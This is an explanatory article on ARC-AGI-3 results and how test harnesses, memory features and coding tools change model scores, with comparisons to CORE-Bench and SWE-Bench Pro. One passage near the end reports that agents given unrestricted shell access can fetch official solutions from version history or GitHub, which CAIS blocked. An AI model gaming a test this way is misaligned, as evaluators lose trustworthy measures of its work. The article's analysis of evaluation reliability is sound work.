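Opus 5 would have needed 8 more points to match Sol's 38.3%, about a third of what Sol gained from OpenAI's settings. There is good reason to expect that Opus 5 would gain something from similar settings. Anthropic's API keeps earlier reasoning by default for recent Claude models, so a harness that discards it is probably as unfamiliar to Opus 5 as it is to Sol.

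Rolling truncation also left most of Opus 5's context window, which holds up to a million tokens, unused. If Claude also reads the grids at about one token per character, the full window could hold about 244 frames, compared with at most 42 in the Standard harness. That would cover most of the 294 actions Opus 5 took in ar25, although retained reasoning would take up some of the space.

Opus 5's gain could also be smaller than Sol's. The experiment with Gemini 3.8 Flash showed that retained reasoning adds less when a model already writes good notes, and Claude models were apparently better at writing notes than OpenAI's. Opus 5 may have preserved its ar25 equations in its visible replies, in which case it had less to recover.

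Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the toolkit's own harness. That result doesn't isolate the effect of retained reasoning or compaction, and ARC Prize hasn't published one that does. Its results page still lists Opus 5 at 30.16% and gives no ARC-AGI-3 score for the model's successor, Opus 5.5.

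## Which test setups does ARC Prize count as fair?

ARC Prize accepts general-purpose API settings such as OpenAI's, and rejects programs that developers wrote for ARC-AGI-3 or filled with advice about it. Its rule was stricter at the launch in March 2026, when every model had to use the same minimal interface. Since September 2026 it has reported separate scores with and without the providers' memory features. General coding agents such as Codex are harder to classify, because people use them for all kinds of work but they also let a model write and run programs.

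### Why did ARC Prize start with one setup for all?

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper states that the official leaderboard will not use a harness, by which it means only a program that adds tools or strategies. All models got the same system prompt and no tools.

The leaderboard is meant to show the public how close leading models are to human-level general intelligence, which ARC Prize takes to mean the ability to handle problems a system was not designed or trained for. The paper compares a model under ideal test conditions to a person who walks into the testing centre without having heard of ARC-AGI-3. A model whose harness contains playing advice is more like a person who has been coached.

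ARC Prize wanted to keep two kinds of overfitting out of the scores. The first, task-specific overfitting, means preparing for particular games. In the extreme case, a program replays a human solution. ARC Prize released such a program as a demonstration, and the paper reports that it scored 100% on the public games. ARC Prize's community leaderboard lists a "Human Intelligence Harness", apparently the same program, at 95.3%.

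Domain-specific overfitting means preparing for this type of game, even without having seen the games in the test. A developer can train a model on thousands of similar synthetic games, or write general strategies for such games into the harness. Even a handpicked set of tools could raise scores this way, according to the paper.

StochasticGoose, by Tufa Labs, won a preview competition in the summer of 2025 by using a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, then trying them. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The best frontier model scored 0.5% at the launch in March 2026, on a different and larger set of games. ARC Prize describes the winning method as an informed search that relied on chance to reach a solution, so few people would take its higher score as a sign of greater general intelligence.

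### What did the Duke harness show?

ARC Prize also hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. A harness from a Duke University team let the model run Python code to search its own record of play. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with this harness on a variant of the game tr87, compared with 0.0% without it. On bp35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

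ARC Prize concluded that the text format of the frames could not be what held the models back, because Opus 4.6 nearly mastered tr87 in that format. It also concluded that harnesses built for particular games were not a useful measure of progress, because their benefits did not carry over to unseen games.

The first conclusion follows from the result, but the second is too strong. The Duke team did not develop its harness on tr87, so the 97.1% score there was a gain on an unseen game. The two scores show that a harness can help enormously on one new game and not at all on another, but they don't show which outcome is more common.

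A later result also makes bp35 look less like a fixed limit. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Duke team's newer harness, which scored 97.4% on the public games with Anthropic's Fable 5, counting the better of up to two attempts at each game. To average that much, it must have scored at least 35% on bp35, even if it scored 100% on the other 24 games. The stronger model may account for this as much as the newer harness does.

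The Duke work is also relevant to OpenAI's complaint in another way. The launch paper calls managing past observations a central challenge in ARC-AGI-3 and warns that a simple rolling window of frames quickly fills a model's context. ARC Prize therefore knew four months before OpenAI's post that memory had a large effect on play. It treated better memory as part of harness research, which it wanted to keep off the official leaderboard.

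### Where did François Chollet draw the line?

The launch rule had not addressed a case like OpenAI's experiment, where the memory features were part of the provider's normal product. In a reply quoted by The Decoder, Chollet rules out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge about the benchmark format". He allows general-purpose API settings if their developers did not create them for ARC-AGI-3 and all API users can turn them on.

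Chollet acknowledged that providers would then run under different settings, which he called "a potential parity issue". He considers this acceptable if the settings and cost are clearly reported.

The launch paper partly anticipated this when it predicted that the best general ideas from harness research would end up behind the providers' APIs, as chain-of-thought reasoning had. Chain-of-thought began as a way for outsiders to prompt a model and later became part of OpenAI's o1. Similarly, compaction began as a command that Codex users typed and became an automatic API feature. Chollet's reply fits the paper's reasoning about overfitting, but it drops the requirement that all models play under identical conditions.

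Each part of his test needs some interpretation:

- **Not developed for the benchmark.** Outsiders can't see why a company built a feature, but dates help. OpenAI introduced its first model trained for compaction in November 2025, before the full benchmark came out. Keeping reasoning across turns by default arrived later, with GPT-5.6, so here the better evidence is that OpenAI uses it in ChatGPT and Codex.
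- **Available to all API users.** This makes it expensive to tune a feature to the games, because paying customers need it for other work. ARC Prize relies on the same pressure elsewhere in its testing policy, which requires a commercial API to earn more than $10 million a month before its models qualify for the verified leaderboard.
- **No knowledge of the format.** This can't be meant literally. Any harness has to turn a grid into text and recognise the permitted actions, and the Standard harness does both. Chollet presumably means knowledge that helps a model play.

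A model can also learn the format during training, which rules about harnesses can't prevent. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on the older static puzzles, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or the colours the numbers stand for. In its reasoning, the model still correctly translated 3 into green and 6 into magenta. ARC Prize concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC-AGI data in training.

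### How does the rule apply to real systems?

All the harness scores in this part come from the 25 public games, although several developers compared them with official scores from the semi-private games.

#### OpenAI's two settings

Retained reasoning and compaction meet Chollet's conditions for a permissible setting because they are general features open to every API customer. But OpenAI met only half of his disclosure condition when it reported the 38.3% score. It named the settings and the length limit but did not publish the cost of the run.

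#### Symbolica's agent

Symbolica's agent is the clearest exclusion. *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (Symbolica, 2026) reports that the agent scored 36.08% with Opus 4.6 on launch day, clearing 113 of 182 levels and finishing seven games at a cost of $1,005. One model instance, the orchestrator, delegates the work to four kinds of subagent (Explorer, Theorist, Tester and Solver), which share a database of hypotheses and findings. Fox and colleagues recalculated the agent's score as 39.0% under the revised scoring rules.

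In the Hacker News discussion *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, lairv relayed Symbolica's argument that its harness was not specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied there that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and pointed to its prompts. A developer who had worked on early versions of Symbolica's toolkit offered a way to reconcile the two statements, explaining that the toolkit is general but any application built with it includes instructions for its particular task. Under Chollet's rule, those instructions are enough to exclude the agent, even if the underlying software is general.

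#### PRO-LONG

PRO-LONG is much harder to classify as fair or unfair. It gives an ordinary coding agent, Codex or Claude Code, a file in which the harness records every action and resulting frame. The model can search this file with text commands or Python. The prompt has only about 30 lines, and the harness uses no subagents. In single attempts limited to 500 actions per game, Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.2%. Fable 5 reached 94.6% with a limit of 2,000 actions.

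A complete, searchable log is about as general as a memory system can be, and it also helped outside ARC-AGI-3. Fox and colleagues tested it on NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. GPT-5.6 played five episodes in a row and, with the log, could look up what had happened in earlier ones. Its best episode averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it.

However, the same team had worked with ARC Prize to develop the earlier Duke harness specifically for ARC-AGI-3. The log also isn't an API setting, so Chollet's permission doesn't cover it, and it is unclear whether his prohibition does.

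#### Prime Intellect's agent with Opus 5

In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present Prime Intellect's harness, which gives a model a persistent Python session, saved memories and the ability to start copies of itself. They report that the harness raised the score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 95.5%. It is general, since they also used it to write emulators for old game consoles, speed up the training of a small language model and play the factory-building game Factorio.

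Karten and colleagues adapted their prompt from PRO-LONG, so the model may have received instructions that the Duke team had refined on these games. Karten and colleagues say the rest of the harness only connects the model to the game and leaves the strategy to the model. Whether the entry breaks Chollet's rule therefore depends on what instructions for playing the prompt contains.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. The 30% matches Opus 5's official score, which ARC Prize measured on the semi-private games. Karten and colleagues describe the official results as external values that do not isolate the effect of the harness, but their abstract omits this caution.

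The same question applies to Strands Agents' 99.95% score with Opus 5. Strands Agents presents its toolkit as the one developers use in production every day, but the program that connects it to the games copies PRO-LONG's design, including the log file. The program's published code has a function named after PRO-LONG.

#### An ordinary coding agent

Codex has no connection with ARC-AGI-3. As a baseline, Fox and colleagues tested it without their log, and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% on average over five runs. The model could write files and run Python, but it had no complete record of play unless it made one. GPT-5.5's official score, on the semi-private games and without these tools, was 0.43%.

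Most of PRO-LONG's result with GPT-5.5 therefore came from a product that anyone can use. More elaborate guidance added little in comparison. WorldModeler, a rival harness for the same model, has a prompt of about 600 lines, two subagents and access to images, yet it scored 45.1% in a single run, against PRO-LONG's 41.2%. These results weaken the idea that a harness's high scores mostly reflect its designers' ingenuity.

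Other general agents did worse. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent with memory and code execution, and got 5.2% with Opus 4.7. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) reports two scores with Gemini 3.1 Pro: 8.25% for an agent called Hermes and 20.54% for the team's own system, also called Continual Harness. Hermes cleared more levels, 70 compared with 64, but on those levels it took an average of 15.3 times as many actions as the human baseline, compared with 1.48 times for Continual Harness.

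Continual Harness is another borderline case. The team first used it to play Pokémon, then made three changes for ARC-AGI-3. One makes the system review its notes whenever it loses a game or clears a level, and another makes it rate its confidence in each remembered rule. Although both were made for the benchmark, they would be useful in many games and don't reveal how any ARC-AGI-3 game works.

| Setup | Model | Public score | What its developers made for ARC-AGI-3 | Under Chollet's rule |
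|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two settings | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | The connection to the games | Allowed |
| Symbolica's agent | Opus 4.6 | 36.1% | Prompts for playing the games | Excluded |
| PRO-LONG | GPT-5.5 | 41.2% | The log and a short prompt | Unclear |
| Prime Agent | Opus 5 | 95.5% | A prompt adapted from PRO-LONG | Unclear |
| Continual Harness | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.5% | Three changes to a general system | Unclear |
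| Codex without the log | GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | A prompt and the connection | Unclear |

### Why are coding tools still excluded?

ARC Prize turns off code execution and other tools by default, and promises to declare any exception in the model's published configuration. It also rules out web search, which could leak the semi-private games. These tool restrictions put Codex, PRO-LONG and Prime Agent outside the official test, whether or not anyone tuned them to the games.

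According to Noqta, ARC Prize takes a similar position, that the main leaderboard should list models with their reasoning settings and exclude full agents such as Codex or Claude Code. Noqta does not say where ARC Prize stated this, but the policy has the same effect.

ARC Prize's justification is that human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so it regards a result from PRO-LONG as the joint performance of a model and its tools. The tools can contribute a lot. In tu93, a maze with guards, GPT-6 Astra used PRO-LONG's code environment to write separate programs for finding routes, handling combat and predicting the guards' patrols. The model wrote the programs itself, but a computer then searched for the routes, which human testers had to do in their heads.

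Fox and colleagues measured how much code matters by giving GPT-5.5 different sets of tools, always with the complete log:

| Tools available | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| All of these, plus writing and editing files | 41.2% |

Python added 11 points, more than any other step, so allowing code execution would change what the benchmark measures, even if every provider offered the same tools.

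The comparison with people gives less support to ARC Prize's position on memory. ARC Prize's stated policy is to try to replicate the same testing procedure for humans and AI, and human testers remember their plan and why they made their last move. By that standard, letting a model retain its reasoning makes the test more like the human one, while giving it a Python interpreter makes it less so. However, people do forget things, and the human testers had no exact record of the last 40 frames to look back on.

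The rule against tools is also limited to the tools that ARC Prize provides, so a company could run code behind its API without showing it to the client. ARC Prize acknowledged this in the launch paper but did not propose a way to detect it.

### What can developers do with a custom agent?

Developers whose systems don't qualify have two other places to show them. One is the community leaderboard, which accepts submissions that are "general purpose and reproducible". ARC Prize applies this rule loosely, since its own entry replays human solutions and so is not really general purpose. ARC Prize also reserves the right to decide what qualifies.

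A few exceptional community entries can move up to the verified leaderboard. ARC Prize's board picks them and may consult its panel of three outside academics. The developers must publish the full system, which has to run in under 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000. ARC Prize then tests it on the semi-private games, where a harness that depends on knowledge of the public games is less likely to succeed.

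The other option is the prize competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, which accepts purpose-built agents. According to ARC Prize, the winner of the first milestone prize, The Duck, works much like the Duke harness. ARC Prize therefore rewards the same kind of program in its competition that it excludes when comparing commercial models. This is consistent because the competition is meant to produce new methods, while the leaderboard is meant to compare models.

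### Should every model play under the same conditions?

Chollet's distinction leaves a disagreement about memory features that are plainly general but differ from one provider to the next.

ARC Prize argues that a shared interface allows a direct comparison between models. If two models receive the same prompt and the same record of play, a difference in their scores can't come from one company's better summarising software. ARC Prize also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to write. Outsiders can also read these notes to study how a model kept track of the game.

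OpenAI argues that test results should reflect how people actually use the models. ChatGPT and Codex customers get retained reasoning and compaction, so a score measured without those features applies to a product that hardly anyone uses. OpenAI says it had also traced an earlier, surprisingly low score on a public benchmark to a generic harness that dropped the model's reasoning.

Li and colleagues found that losing earlier reasoning hurts some models' performance far more than others', so an identical interface can still put some models at a disadvantage. Noqta argues that no harness is neutral, because every choice about memory or formatting suits some models better than others. The same objection applies equally to provider features. If one company has better compaction than another, its model will score higher without being any better at learning new games.

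Both results measure the model together with its test setup, and which test is better depends on what the reader needs to know. A company choosing a model for week-long projects can use the provider's memory features, so it should want a score that includes them. The Standard harness is more informative for a researcher who wants to know whether a model can judge for itself what is worth remembering.

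### What did the policy of September 2026 settle?

ARC Prize decided to publish scores from both setups, and announced this with its results for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own memory features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact the history when it gets long. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the two labels and puts purpose-built Kaggle systems in a separate category.

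The policy resolves the main point in OpenAI's favour, because ARC Prize now officially accepts settings like the ones OpenAI used for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also keeps the original test, so ARC Prize can still compare providers under the same conditions. Readers who see a score of 99.9% can tell from the label that the model kept its reasoning, which they couldn't tell from the unlabelled figures that circulated in July.

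In its announcement, ARC Prize says it will report both results from now on, but in its testing policy it says only that it "may" report results under the two conditions. It doesn't specify in either text which score determines the best model, even though a model could lead under one condition and trail under the other.

The definition of the Provider Adapter harness is also open-ended. It covers context-management features designed by the provider, such as retained reasoning and compaction. A feature that carried lessons from one game to the next could be general purpose and available to every customer, and so pass Chollet's test. But it would conflict with the official leaderboard's assumption, described by Fox and colleagues, that runs are independent and share no information between games. The community leaderboard already lists an agent that learns across games, with a score of 63.1%.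 If a provider built something similar into its API, ARC Prize would have to decide whether to count it as memory or as practice for the test.

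## What happened when ARC Prize tested models both ways?

In September 2026, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra through the 55 semi-private games in both harnesses. Astra scored 36 to 81 percentage points higher in the Provider Adapter harness, depending on its reasoning effort, and cost less at every effort level. By December, several models had scored close to 100% with their providers' memory features, but the best score in the Standard harness was 81.2%.

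### GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort

ARC Prize published these results on 3 September 2026:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 points |
| Xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 points |
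| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 points |

Reasoning effort affected scores a lot in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the other, and the gap between the two was widest at low effort. This may be because a model that has to work out the rules again on every turn often can't do enough reasoning at low effort, while one that keeps its earlier work can reach the same understanding in small steps over many turns.

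The best Provider Adapter score came at high effort, 1.3 points above the score at max effort. The difference is probably due to chance, because each effort level was run only once and a single game out of 55 counts for more than 1.3 points.

Chance is less likely to explain the odd result at the bottom of the Standard column, where Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. The 17.7-point difference is about three times the typical difference between two single runs in Lehmann and Vahdati's repeated tests, although they measured other runs on the public games. ARC Prize doesn't explain the result. With private reasoning turned off, Astra may have done its thinking in its visible replies, which the Standard harness carries forward. At low effort, it would have done some of that thinking in private, and the harness would have discarded it. Anyone could test this by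 checking ARC Prize's replays of the public games to see whether Astra's replies were longer with no reasoning than with low reasoning.

With no reasoning, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than it scored with max reasoning effort in the Standard harness. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology site The Next Web, concludes that the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning.

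If the "none" setting really turns off private reasoning, the model had none to retain, so the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% must have come from compaction or from another difference between the harnesses, such as a longer record of play. That would fit the experiment with Gemini 3.8 Flash, in which summaries closed most of the gap as long as the model took notes. Retained reasoning could still matter more at higher efforts, where the model writes more reasoning that could be lost.

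### Why did the better runs cost less?

The Standard harness cost 1.5 times as much as the Provider Adapter harness at max effort and 2.5 times as much at medium. The six Standard runs cost about $240,000 in total, and the six Provider Adapter runs cost about $118,000. Astra also cleared less of the games with the Standard harness, so each percentage point of its score cost far more.

More surprisingly, the Provider Adapter runs became cheaper as Astra reasoned more, probably because a model that thinks longer makes fewer moves, and each move requires another request that includes the record of play. Suppose reading the record costs 10 cents per move. If thinking adds 2 cents per move, a 300-move run costs $36. If thinking adds 5 cents per move but the run takes only 200 moves, it costs $30.

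The Standard harness followed this pattern except at low effort, which cost less than medium. Low effort may have cost less because Astra failed early, and ARC Prize's limit on actions ends such games before later levels add to the cost.

ARC Prize also reports that the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.66 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens. The two figures cover different sets of runs:

- **Speed.** ARC Prize added up the recorded time for the public and semi-private games at all six efforts. This includes games that Astra failed to finish, so part of the difference could come from long, unsuccessful attempts in the Standard harness.
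- **Tokens.** ARC Prize compared only the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses. If it tested all 80 games at all six efforts, that is about a third of the 480 possible combinations. They are probably the easier ones, because Astra could solve them even in the Standard harness.

TNW applies both figures to the 167 combinations, but ARC Prize's wording limits only the token saving to them. OpenAI reported a sixfold reduction for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it counted only output tokens. ARC Prize's 49% reduction covers all tokens, most of which are input in a long game, so the two reductions aren't comparable.

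Even the cheapest run cost far more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. According to its notes, ARC Prize's leaderboard also shows only systems below that amount, so ARC Prize evidently makes exceptions. Human testers cost much less, an estimated $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, compared with about $342 per game for Astra's run at 99.9%.

### What did Astra write down for itself?

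Astra invented a very compact shorthand for its notes. In the game s5i5, where the player changes the length of coloured mechanisms and rotates a hub, one note began "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1", which recorded the level, the hub's position and the length of a mechanism. A three-step plan for the same game took up 40 characters, about a hundredth of the length of a full frame in the most compact text format.

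These notes partly make up for the loss of a model's private reasoning, because the model doesn't have to work out its plans or test the controls again. ARC Prize's example comes from frame 708 of the game wa30. If the Standard harness still had its July limit of 175,000 characters, at least 94% of the game's frames had dropped out of the record by then, and Astra depended on whatever it had kept copying into newer replies.

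GPT-5.6 Sol could take notes in the same way, and scored 7.8% in the Standard harness at max effort, against Astra's 62.7%. Better notes probably account for part of the gap, but Astra is also a stronger model in general, and ARC Prize did not test Astra without note-taking.

At the same effort, Astra still scored 36 points lower with the notes than with the provider's memory features. ARC Prize's example notes contain positions, controls and plans, but no rejected theories or reasons for believing a rule. A model that reads such a note later can follow the plan, but may struggle to tell which part to doubt if the plan fails.

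Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that AI systems need explicit, symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he welcomes the notes as a vindication, but he also says the key question is how robust this ability is. ARC Prize's examples aren't enough to answer it, because they come from two games and ARC Prize doesn't report how often Astra's notes were wrong or left out something it needed.

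### Does this confirm what OpenAI reported in July?

ARC Prize's testing confirms that memory features of this kind can greatly raise scores on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize did not retest GPT-5.6 Sol, so its testing doesn't confirm that the model's score tripled.

ARC Prize's test removes several doubts about OpenAI's experiment. ARC Prize ran both harnesses itself, so OpenAI could not choose the best of several attempts. ARC Prize accepts donations and API credits from AI companies, but its policy gives donors no influence over tests or publication. The games were unpublished, so Astra is much less likely to have seen them in training. Some could have leaked through earlier tests, but a model that had memorised the games should do well in either harness, and Astra scored only 17.5% at low effort in the Standard one. Astra also scored higher in the Provider Adapter harness at all six effort levels,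 and the smallest gap was larger than the 25 points OpenAI had reported for Sol.

The size of the effect is harder to generalize from one model to the other. Astra's score rose by a factor of 1.6 at max effort and 5.6 at low effort, so the multiplier varies even for a single model. At max effort, Astra's score could not have tripled, because it started at 62.7%. Sol's score rose by a larger factor than Astra's did at max effort, but Astra recovered a larger share of the points it had been missing. The provider's features recovered 96% of those points for Astra, while OpenAI's two settings recovered 29% for Sol. Unlike Astra, Sol still failed at much of the benchmark when it could remember its play.

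Like OpenAI, ARC Prize switched both features on together, so its results don't show how much each one contributed. The only clue is indirect and comes from the runs without reasoning.

The new scores soon led to another misleading comparison. OpenAI announced in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". According to TNW, many reports, including its own launch coverage, compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. But Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard one. Of the 92-point gap, 55 points are the difference between the two models in the Standard harness, and the other 37 are the difference between Astra's best scores in the two harnesses. The split could look different if it were calculated from Sol's score on these games with both settings on, but ARC Prize hasn't published that score.

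### How did later models score?

By late November, ARC Prize's results list showed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reported. The list gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't show which harness was used.

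ARC Prize released more detailed results on 4 December 2026, which Hamza Faisal summarised for the news site Paktechstan. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the Provider Adapter harness and 70.3% in the Standard one. Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier Google model, scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 held the record for the Standard harness with 81.2%.

Given that record, any score on the list above 81.2% must come from the Provider Adapter harness, because ARC Prize uses only these two harnesses for its official results.

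| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% (inferred) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | — | 99.09% (inferred) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | — | 96.37% (inferred) |

Neither the list nor Faisal's summary gives a Standard score for Gemini 4 Carbon or GPT-6.1 Sol.

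The same reasoning doesn't work for lower scores. The list has Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44%, which would put it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra if this is a Standard score, but more than 20 points behind every model in the table if it is a Provider Adapter score. The list also includes GPT-5.6's 7.78% and Claude Opus 5's 30.16%, which date from before ARC Prize introduced the second harness. A reader who compares scores from July to November is therefore comparing different models and different harnesses at once. ARC Prize's promise to label its results was meant to prevent this confusion.

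Models from Google and Anthropic also made large gains. Argon gained 48 points, more than GPT-6 Astra did at max or high effort, and Fable 5.2 gained 16.5.

Claude's gain was limited because Fable 5.2 started at 81.2% and could not have risen more than 18.8 points. When every model ends up near 100%, each model's gain depends mostly on how far below 100% its Standard score was. The results therefore don't show that Claude benefits least from its provider's features.

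### What can the choice of harness still reveal?

The Provider Adapter harness can no longer rank the strongest models reliably. GPT-6 scored 99.95% on ARC Prize's list, which reports an extra decimal place. It fell short of a perfect score by less than 3% of the credit for one game, Gemini 4 Carbon by half a game's credit, and Fable 5.2 by one and a quarter games' credit. GPT-6 Astra's own scores varied by more than that between effort levels, and at the highest levels, more effort did not consistently raise the score.

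The Standard harness still separates the same models by wide margins, and it ranks them differently. GPT-6.2 Astra is 11 points behind Fable 5.2 on this harness, but 2 points ahead with provider features. The Standard score also rose by almost 8 points from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, a gain the Provider Adapter score couldn't show because it was already close to the maximum.

The high Provider Adapter scores also make the Standard scores easier to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% could have come from forgetting or from confusion. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon can each solve nearly all the games when they keep their earlier work, so most of what they lose in the Standard harness must come from the conditions there. The differences between their Standard scores largely reflect how well each model copes by taking notes and working things out again.

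Fable 5.2's lead fits earlier signs that Claude models take better notes than GPT and Gemini models. But the lead comes from single runs, and Faisal's summary doesn't give the effort levels. With GPT-6 Astra, effort alone changed the Standard score by up to 45 points.

Action counts could still distinguish models in the Provider Adapter harness, because a level's score stops rising at 1.15, which a model reaches by using about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline. GPT-6 Astra at max effort used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average and beat the baseline on 96% of levels. A later model that used half as many actions as Astra would score no higher on most levels.

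ARC Prize had expected models to remain less efficient than people for longer, solving games only after much more trial and error. It now describes a nearly binary pattern in which a leading model, once it understands a game's mechanics, usually plays about as efficiently as a person. If that also holds in the Standard harness, models lose most of their points there by failing to clear levels, not through inefficient play on the levels they clear.

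ARC-AGI-3 is still unsolved in ARC Prize's 2026 competition, which requires open-source systems that run without internet access, so entrants can't call GPT or Claude. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. Fox and colleagues won first place for the best paper with the approach behind PRO-LONG.

ARC Prize does not treat the near-perfect scores as proof of general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most problems outside a test. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require a model to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

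## Do test settings change scores this much on other benchmarks?

Test settings sometimes change scores this much on other benchmarks, but most of the effects researchers have measured are smaller than the near-tripling on ARC-AGI-3. Changing only the harness nearly doubled one model's score on a benchmark of scientific computing tasks but made no measurable difference to the same model on a set of long software tasks. These results support OpenAI's general claim that evaluations rarely measure a model in isolation.

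### Which earlier score did OpenAI mean?

OpenAI had earlier traced a low score on another benchmark to dropped reasoning, but its post doesn't name that benchmark. One candidate is SWE-rebench, a coding benchmark that keeps adding recent problems from software projects.

According to SWE-rebench's update notes, its developers tested nearly all models through the Chat Completions API in September 2025. GPT-5 did worse at high reasoning effort than at medium. Doubling the number of steps it could take raised its high-effort score only from 36.3% to 38.3%, so the developers suspected the model needed its earlier reasoning. They ran GPT-5 at medium effort through the Responses API with its reasoning kept, and it solved 41.2% of the problems. They left this result off the leaderboard because their harness did not yet keep reasoning for other reasoning models. In the November 2025 update, they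 switched all OpenAI models to the Responses API with reasoning kept.

This fits OpenAI's description, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. The effect was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. SWE-rebench doesn't report a medium-effort score without retained reasoning, but that score must have been above the 36.3% at high effort, so retaining the reasoning added less than 5 points.

### Does a new harness change which model wins?

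CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project, built a standard harness called CORE-Agent so that it could compare models under the same conditions. In December 2025, HAL's team reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the researcher Nicholas Carlini had got a much better result with Anthropic's Claude Code. The team checked his result and published scores for four models:

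| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 fell from first place to last. Its drop was only four of the benchmark's 45 tasks and could be chance, but Opus 4.5 gained 16 tasks. Opus 4.5's better run was also cheaper, at $87 with Claude Code compared with $169 with CORE-Agent, according to HAL's pages *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*.

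HAL's team doesn't know what caused the jump. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Opus 4.5's further increase from 78% to 95% came from the team correcting grading errors by hand, not from the harness.

The order of models also depends on the setup in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, tests all models in Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a command line. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, it compares these scores with runs in OpenAI's Codex and with the companies' own figures:

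| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Reported by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | — | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6 points in Terminus-2, but GPT-5.4 leads by 4 points in the developers' figures. Among the GPT models that CAIS tested, Codex's advantage ranged from 4 points for GPT-5.4 to 25 for GPT-5.

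A harness can also inflate a score by giving the agent unrestricted access to the command line, which lets it find the official solution in the project's version history or download it from GitHub. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub to prevent this.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,859 test runs from 22 benchmarks. They estimated how well the ranking of models in one harness matches the ranking in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.85, depending on the benchmark.

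Adding more tasks does little to fix an unreliable ranking. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a ranking on one benchmark can rise only to

ceiling = M / (M + I / n)

where M is the variation in scores due to lasting differences between models, I is the variation due to some models suiting some harnesses better, and n is the number of harnesses. If M and I are equal, the ceiling is 0.5 with one harness and 0.8 with four. In the data that Hardy and colleagues studied, unlimited tasks would have improved reliability by at most about 0.1. These estimates are rough, because each of the nine benchmarks they took from HAL had only two or three harnesses.

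### Where did the harness hardly matter?

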